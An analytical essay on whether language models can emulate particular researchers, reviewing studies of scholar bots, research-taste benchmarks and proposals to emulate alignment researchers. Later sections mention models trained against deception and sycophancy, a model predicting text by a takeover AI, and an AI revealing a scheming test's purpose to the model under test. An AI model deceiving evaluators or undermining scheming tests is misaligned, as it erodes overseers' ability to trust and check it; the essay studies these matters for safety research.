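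This is impressive work for a model that had only written instructions. But the study can't show how much the instructions contributed, because it doesn't report scores for a plain model. Deng and Liu say that ordinary versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude failed to reach a passing standard across the same tasks. However, this was the author's judgment, and the three academics' reports cover only the bots. A fair test would have given the academics unlabeled reviews by the bots and by GPT-5.4 with equally detailed instructions for reviewing well.

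The test materials, including the proposal and the manuscript, were also the author's own. Ten research students who tried the bots rated them 6.7 out of 7 on average, but all ten knew the author.

### Good work and a good likeness

Even a fair comparison with a plain model would have shown only that the instructions improve the work, not that the work resembles the scholar's. Suppose Scholar A usually sends editors one irritable paragraph about a manuscript's main flaw. A bot that wrote four pages of patient, well-organized advice would be a poor emulation, but it might be the better reviewer and would probably score higher than a bot that wrote the irritable paragraph.

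The scholars themselves could have judged how closely the bots resembled them. One scholar inspected their own bot in a face-to-face discussion, but the paper doesn't report that scholar's opinion.

Deng and Liu offer some evidence that the bots resemble the scholars. Evaluators praised Scholar A's bot for drawing careful distinctions between concepts and Scholar B's for turning concepts into research designs, which matches how the two scholars are known to work. These differences persisted when the bots swapped speaking order in the debates, so the bots were probably not just GPT-5.4 with different names. But any two different sets of instructions should produce two consistent characters, so this consistency doesn't show that the bots are accurate.

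To test how closely the bots imitate the scholars, researchers could ask the scholars to review a new manuscript before seeing the bots' reviews. Colleagues could then try to match each unlabeled bot review with the review written by the scholar it imitates. The Dennett experiment came closer to this design, because Dennett answered the same questions as the model.

The distinction matters less for the paper's main argument, which is about jobs. Deng and Liu worry that universities will replace scholars with bots built from their publications as soon as the bots are good enough, even if they are inaccurate copies. That could well happen, and if a plain model did the work equally well, universities wouldn't need the scholars' publications.

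*MirrorMind* includes another example of useful work that provides little evidence of likeness. For difficult questions that span several sciences, the system selected emulated scientists, had them write plans for answering, and gave the combined plan to another model. The number of correct answers rose from three to six out of 50. That is too few questions to establish an improvement, and plans from generic experts in the same fields might have helped just as much.

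People who use emulated researchers often can't tell the two apart either. *DeepConnect* (Feng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that helps scientists find collaborators in other fields. Before writing to a professor, the user can rehearse the conversation with GPT-5.1, which plays the professor based on their papers' abstracts. Twelve researchers tried the tool and rated the rehearsal 4.75 out of 5 for helping them explore what a potential collaborator knows.

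Some users began with simulations of professors they already knew and moved on to strangers once the answers seemed right. But the study doesn't report how often the answers were right, and the professors didn't check them. In a separate evaluation, users rated three other parts of the tool in detail, but not the simulated professors.

Simulations of researchers already affect the people they imitate. One user, choosing among three similarly ranked professors for a project, talked to a simulation of each and picked the professor whose simulation gave the most relevant answers. The answers were based on real publications, but the professors who weren't chosen had no chance to answer the user's questions themselves.

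### Why the verdicts differ

The three main studies asked for different things and judged them by different standards.

| Study | What the model had to do | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Write an approach to a problem from a new topic | Thinking as the researcher does, according to three doctoral students | 0–2% of answers |
| *MirrorMind* | Pick the scientist's next paper from ten | The publication record | 49–52% correct |
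| Deng and Liu | Review, supervise, lecture and debate | Academic quality, according to three senior academics | Senior Lecturer or higher |

A single emulation could receive all three verdicts. Suppose a chemist has written thirty papers about batteries. An emulation of her could pick her next battery paper from a list of ten, because the other nine are about something else, and could write an excellent review of a manuscript on electrolytes. But if she then moved into water treatment, the emulation might predict that she would treat a contaminated well as any competent chemist would, when she would actually try something she learned from a failed battery.

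Choosing an answer is also easier for a model than writing one. When Du and colleagues tested simulated individuals, the same model did worse at writing a person's reply than at picking the real one from a list. With ten options, a model can succeed by ruling out the nine wrong ones, without coming up with the researcher's idea itself, as it must when writing the answer.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, found a similar gap for whole research communities. They gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their research proposals with papers the same communities published in 2026. As a whole, the proposals covered tasks and methods much as the communities did, but they rarely included the concrete approaches that researchers went on to use. Predicting how one particular person will tackle a problem is probably harder than predicting an approach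 that anyone in the field will use.

### Predicting which ideas a researcher will favor

Researchers also show judgment in choosing which ideas are worth pursuing, which is often called research taste. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) tested this with 19 machine learning papers that appeared after the models' stated training cutoffs. Eight models read a summary of each paper's goal and results, then chose between a next step its authors had recommended and a plausible one from a similar paper. Each model judged all 80 pairs in both orders and counted as agreeing with the authors only if it chose their direction both times, which would happen 25% of the time by guessing.

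The models agreed with the authors on 45% to 67.5% of the pairs. Always choosing the option whose text most resembled the paper's would have scored 80%, so the models were not just matching words. They consistently preferred the other direction in 15% to 36% of pairs.

The models might have thought the authors were wrong. To check this, Trehan and Chopra returned to the pairs on which the models had consistently disagreed with the authors and asked the models to predict what the authors would choose. Most of the disagreements remained, so the models seem to have misjudged the authors' choices as well as disagreeing with them.

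The models knew nothing about these authors except the summary, though, and people also found the task hard. In a small pilot, ten participants chose the authors' direction 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They saw each pair only once, so their score isn't comparable with the models'. The authors' recommendations also may not reliably reflect their taste, since papers often suggest future work that nobody on the team intends to do.

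It is better to ask the researchers directly, as Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) did in *TIGER*. They had two PhD researchers each rate 2,000 ideas that models had written in response to 400 research requests. The team then trained a separate model on each person's ratings for 320 of the requests, and tested whether it could predict which ideas that person preferred for the other 80. They also tested each model on the other person's ratings, a control that most of these studies lack.

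| Whose preferences the model predicted | Trained on that person's ratings | Trained on the other person's ratings | Best model trained on an AI's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 76.6% | 74.7% | 67.1% |
| Second researcher | 80.0% | 74.6% | 62.0% |

Guessing would score 50%. A model trained on the other person's ratings achieved 93% of the improvement over guessing for the first researcher and 82% for the second. Most of what the models learned was therefore taste the two researchers shared, although the second researcher's own ratings added something. Another pair might have had less in common. The requests ranged from mathematics to public policy, and someone's particular taste may matter more within their own specialty.

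The *TIGER* team then used these models to train a small idea generator for each researcher. The researchers preferred its ideas to GPT-4.1's in 19 of 30 comparisons and 17 of 30, neither clearly better than chance. They did not compare ideas from their own generator with those from each other's, so it isn't known whether each generator had learned anything specific to its researcher. Each researcher had by then rated 2,000 ideas, far more than most would be willing to rate.

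## Whether present fidelity is enough for emulated researchers to do useful research

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Some think the field is moving too slowly and that emulations of its best researchers could speed it up.

### What the proposals ask for

Alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth online) considered simulating a group of alignment researchers and having them solve alignment. He calls this easily the best of the "Dumb Alignment Ideas". The emulations should do no worse than the researchers would have done, and they could work faster. If the training works as intended, they should be about as trustworthy as the people they imitate.

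Ideally, a computer would simulate the researchers' brains in a safe environment for a long time, but nobody can do this yet. People usually propose having a language model predict a researcher's writing instead, such as a post by Wentworth from 2050. The post would be useful only if it contained new ideas, so the model would have to go far beyond anything in its training text. Wentworth also worries about a model that predicts too well. If it assigns a high probability to AI having taken over by 2050, it may predict what that AI would write under his name. He therefore recommends asking for work from the near future, and thinks imitation can help much only if the field is already fairly close to a solution.

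*Project “MIRI as a Service”*, named after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment organization, proposes a method people can use now, which is to collect everything a researcher has written, fine-tune the best available model on it, and repeat this whenever a better model appears. Users could then ask the emulation how to get around a security measure or what is wrong with their own solution to alignment. One reader suggested comparing the emulation's answers with the researcher's and having the researcher rate how good a substitute it is in several respects.

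In *Guardian Angels* (2026), the essayist Gwern Branwen proposes a model that would keep training on one person's writing, messages and corrections, and would ask that person whenever it was unsure. Gwern wants his own emulation to make him 100 times as productive, which he calculates as one to three good essays a day. He finds current chatbots bad at imitating him, and thinks GPT-3 understood him better in 2020 than GPT-5.5 Pro does in 2026.

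Only the person being emulated would judge the result, by measures such as how often they endorse the emulation's work and how much they edit its drafts. Gwern's test is whether the person can say "that is what I would have said—but better". This is a sensible test of usefulness but a confusing test of fidelity, because any improvement departs from what the person would have written.

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* focuses more on trust. It argues that many people could rely on a faster copy of themselves because the copy would care about the same things, and it imagines such copies doing alignment research 100 times faster. However, it warns against building them by fine-tuning a large existing model, and instead proposes training a new one from scratch, using recordings of the person's brain activity as well as their behavior. Even then, the imitation might fail in unfamiliar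 situations, and the copy would tend to drift from the original over time.

### From a likeness to comparable research

The argument for emulating researchers with today's language models can be summarized as three inferences, each of which could fail and needs its own test. The first is that an emulation that sounds like the researcher probably has the researcher's opinions. The second is that if it has those opinions, it will make the same choices on new questions. The third is that if it makes the same choices, it will produce comparable research.

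Similarity in style is the easiest to test, but it is a poor guide to whether an emulation shares the researcher's opinions. To test that, the researcher should answer new questions before seeing the emulation's answers, then answer them again a few weeks later. An emulation of someone else in the same subfield should answer the same questions, because alignment researchers agree about many things and an emulation could score well by giving the field's usual opinions, much as digital twins drift toward average answers.

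Choices are harder to test because they arise in the middle of a project. A researcher has to decide which experiment to run next, whether to believe a surprising result and when to give up. Published papers leave most of this out, so the researcher would have to keep a private record of each decision and what they knew at the time. The emulation would then get the same information and make its own choice. Nobody seems to have done this. The closest attempt is the benchmark built from 217 AI researchers' papers, in which a researcher's earlier papers did not help models approach a new topic as that researcher did.

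To judge the research itself, experts would need to compare finished work by the researcher, the emulation and a plain model, all given the same time and computing power. Without the plain model, they couldn't tell whether imitating the researcher had helped, which was the problem with the bots of two heritage scholars. The emulation could make all the researcher's choices and still do worse research, because it would keep the faults of the model it runs on, such as making things up or losing track of a long task.

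### How small disagreements add up

Suppose a project involves 20 choices, each of which depends on the results of earlier ones. If the emulation agrees with the researcher on each choice with probability p, and disagreements are independent, the chance that it makes all 20 choices as the researcher would is p²⁰.

| Agreement on each choice | Chance of making all 20 choices the same way | Choice by which the paths have probably separated |
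|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 7th |
| 95% | 36% | 14th |
| 98% | 67% | 35th |

An emulation that agreed with a researcher on 90% of new decisions would be impressive by current standards, but in a project with 20 decisions, it would probably make a different choice from the researcher before the halfway point. Measuring the agreement rate precisely enough would also be difficult. If the researcher checked 100 decisions and agreed with 90, the true rate could be anywhere from about 83% to 94%, and the chance of matching all 20 decisions anywhere from 2% to 29%.

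But researchers wouldn't reliably repeat their own paths either. Someone who would make the same choice again 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of repeating all 20 choices. It is fairer to compare the emulation's 12% with this 36% than with 100%.

Different research approaches can also be equally good. One researcher might study deception by training a model to lie, and another by looking for lies that existing models already tell, and both could learn something important. An emulation does no harm if it disagrees with the original researcher about which of two similar models to test. But it may waste months if it accepts a result that the researcher would have recognized as a bug.

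It would therefore be more useful to measure how often the researcher is willing to continue from the emulation's choice, even if they would have chosen differently. This is close to the endorsement rate in *Guardian Angels*. People can judge an emulation of themselves generously, so the test should mix in choices from an emulation of someone else and leave all the choices unlabeled.

The emulation could also ask for help. Gwern wants this, and a comment on Wentworth's post suggests that an emulation could occasionally check its predictions with the real researcher. Suppose a project has 15 routine choices and 5 hard ones, and an emulation agrees with the researcher on 98% of routine choices but only 66% of hard ones. It agrees on 90% of the choices on average, but has only a 9% chance of matching all 20. If it leaves the 5 hard choices to the researcher, that chance rises to 74%.

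This only works if the emulation can identify the hard choices. It also limits how much time the emulation can save, because however fast it runs, it has to wait for the researcher to think about the 5 questions that most need thought.

### Whether the model needs to resemble anyone

If a model can do good alignment research in its own right, it doesn't need to resemble a particular researcher. The best evidence that models can do such research comes from problems where a computer can score the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten faults in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). Five copies worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tested them, read one another's results and tried again.

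For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model's score on a test the automated researchers had never seen. In an early trial on a much more capable model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours developing training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. That version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behavior, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training.

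Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety research to spend up to eight hours each developing an idea for one fault, covering seven of the faults in total. The team then carried out the ideas. For each of the seven, the best automated method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. The comparison favored the automated methods, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, and the best automated method was selected from about 150.

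Another of their experiments is more relevant to emulation. The automated researchers started from one of the human ideas in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30, and both groups did about equally well. So on problems like these, a particular researcher's idea made no measurable difference, and an emulation of that researcher might not either. The comparison is limited, though, because the runs that started from a human idea received only that one written idea, whereas a good emulation would apply the researcher's judgment throughout.

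Models may also be good at directing their own experiments. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) mention analyses that rate AI's "experimental research taste" above a human expert baseline. But models seem weaker at deciding what to study. When Hall and Myers compared AI research with the published work of a leading political scientist, the newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

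Alignment research depends heavily on picking good questions, and *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge them. Ten AI safety researchers scored proposals for four-month projects, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher confidently scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Models had to predict which proposal that researcher preferred. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, which is only just distinguishable from guessing. Other researchers agreed with the preferences an estimated 77% of the time.

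In December 2025 the team also generated 40 proposals with AI, picked the best two, and entered them in a real selection round against proposals by professional researchers. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last, and nobody noticed that a model had written them.

Models can already do useful alignment research without resembling any particular researcher, when people choose the problem and there is a good way to score the result. They have not yet shown that they can choose problems as well as experienced researchers can.

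### TASTE as a test of emulation

The standard prompt in *TASTE* tells the model to predict one specific researcher's taste but identifies the researcher only by an anonymous label, so the model has no information about that person. Claude Opus 5 got 51% right with this prompt and 62% when Baig and colleagues asked for its own judgment instead. Other models did slightly better or worse, with no clear pattern.

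In another version, much closer to a real emulation, the models also received examples of the researchers' earlier scores, rankings and comments. Kimi K3 improved from 59% to 66%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 48% to 54%. Fable 5 stayed about the same, and Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. With only 92 pairs, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

The models' explanations suggest that they drew rules from the examples. One model, for instance, made a rule of a researcher's tendency to mark down proposals that relied heavily on synthetic data. Baig and colleagues saw such rules often. The rules may reflect real tendencies, but a model that applies them mechanically will produce a caricature of the researcher's taste.

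The 77% baseline from other researchers estimates how well we could predict one researcher's strong preferences by asking a colleague. None of the models reached it, even with the examples, so they predicted a researcher's taste less well than a colleague would have. But the evidence comes from very few people, as three researchers supplied 79 of the 92 preferences.

### What one person's judgment could add

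*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why a score is often unavailable. Some research tasks are crisp, meaning that experts can agree on whether an answer is correct, as with a mathematical proof. Others are fuzzy, and on some of these human judgment is systematically flawed. An important example is deciding whether a collection of experiments shows that a new AI system is safe. If ten reassuring experiments all rest on the same assumption, they may provide little more evidence than one. Nobody can check the conclusion by releasing the system, because a mistake could be catastrophic.

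Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI researchers to make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For instance, an AI might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

Emulating a particular person could be most valuable for reviewing research. If people trust a certain researcher to notice weak assumptions, an emulation could look for them in thousands of results that the researcher has no time to read. It might also make the same kinds of mistakes as the researcher, which colleagues already know how to catch.

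These benefits depend on reproducing the researcher's reasoning. An emulation that reproduced only the researcher's voice would share the blind spots of the model it runs on. If the same model had done the research, the emulation's approval would only look like an independent opinion. A thousand emulations of the same person would also share that person's blind spots, so their agreement should count for little more than one opinion. Because human judgment is unreliable on these tasks, even a perfect emulation would sometimes be wrong for the same reasons as the researcher.

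The researchers in *TASTE* disagreed so often that the choice of whom to emulate could matter a great deal. Before discussing the proposals, they agreed on which was better only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues had a model classify the reasons for 129 disagreements. About 44% came from different expectations about AI systems and research techniques, or from giving different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. Another 32% came from misreading a proposal, finding its text confusing or not knowing about earlier work. An emulation should reproduce a researcher's expectations and priorities, but it need not misread proposals as often as the researcher does.

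It isn't clear how much of this disagreement reflects lasting differences between the researchers, because nobody asked them to score the same proposals again later. A better test would have more researchers score more proposals twice, some time apart. It would then check whether an emulation built from a researcher's record predicts their later scores better than a colleague's scores do, and better than the same model does without the record.

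An emulation that passed the test would still need regular checks, because its work could move on to questions unlike those in the test. The researcher it emulates could answer a random sample of the questions it had handled, before seeing its answers. When nobody can verify the research itself, comparing the two sets of answers is the most direct way to find out whether the emulation still judges as the researcher would.
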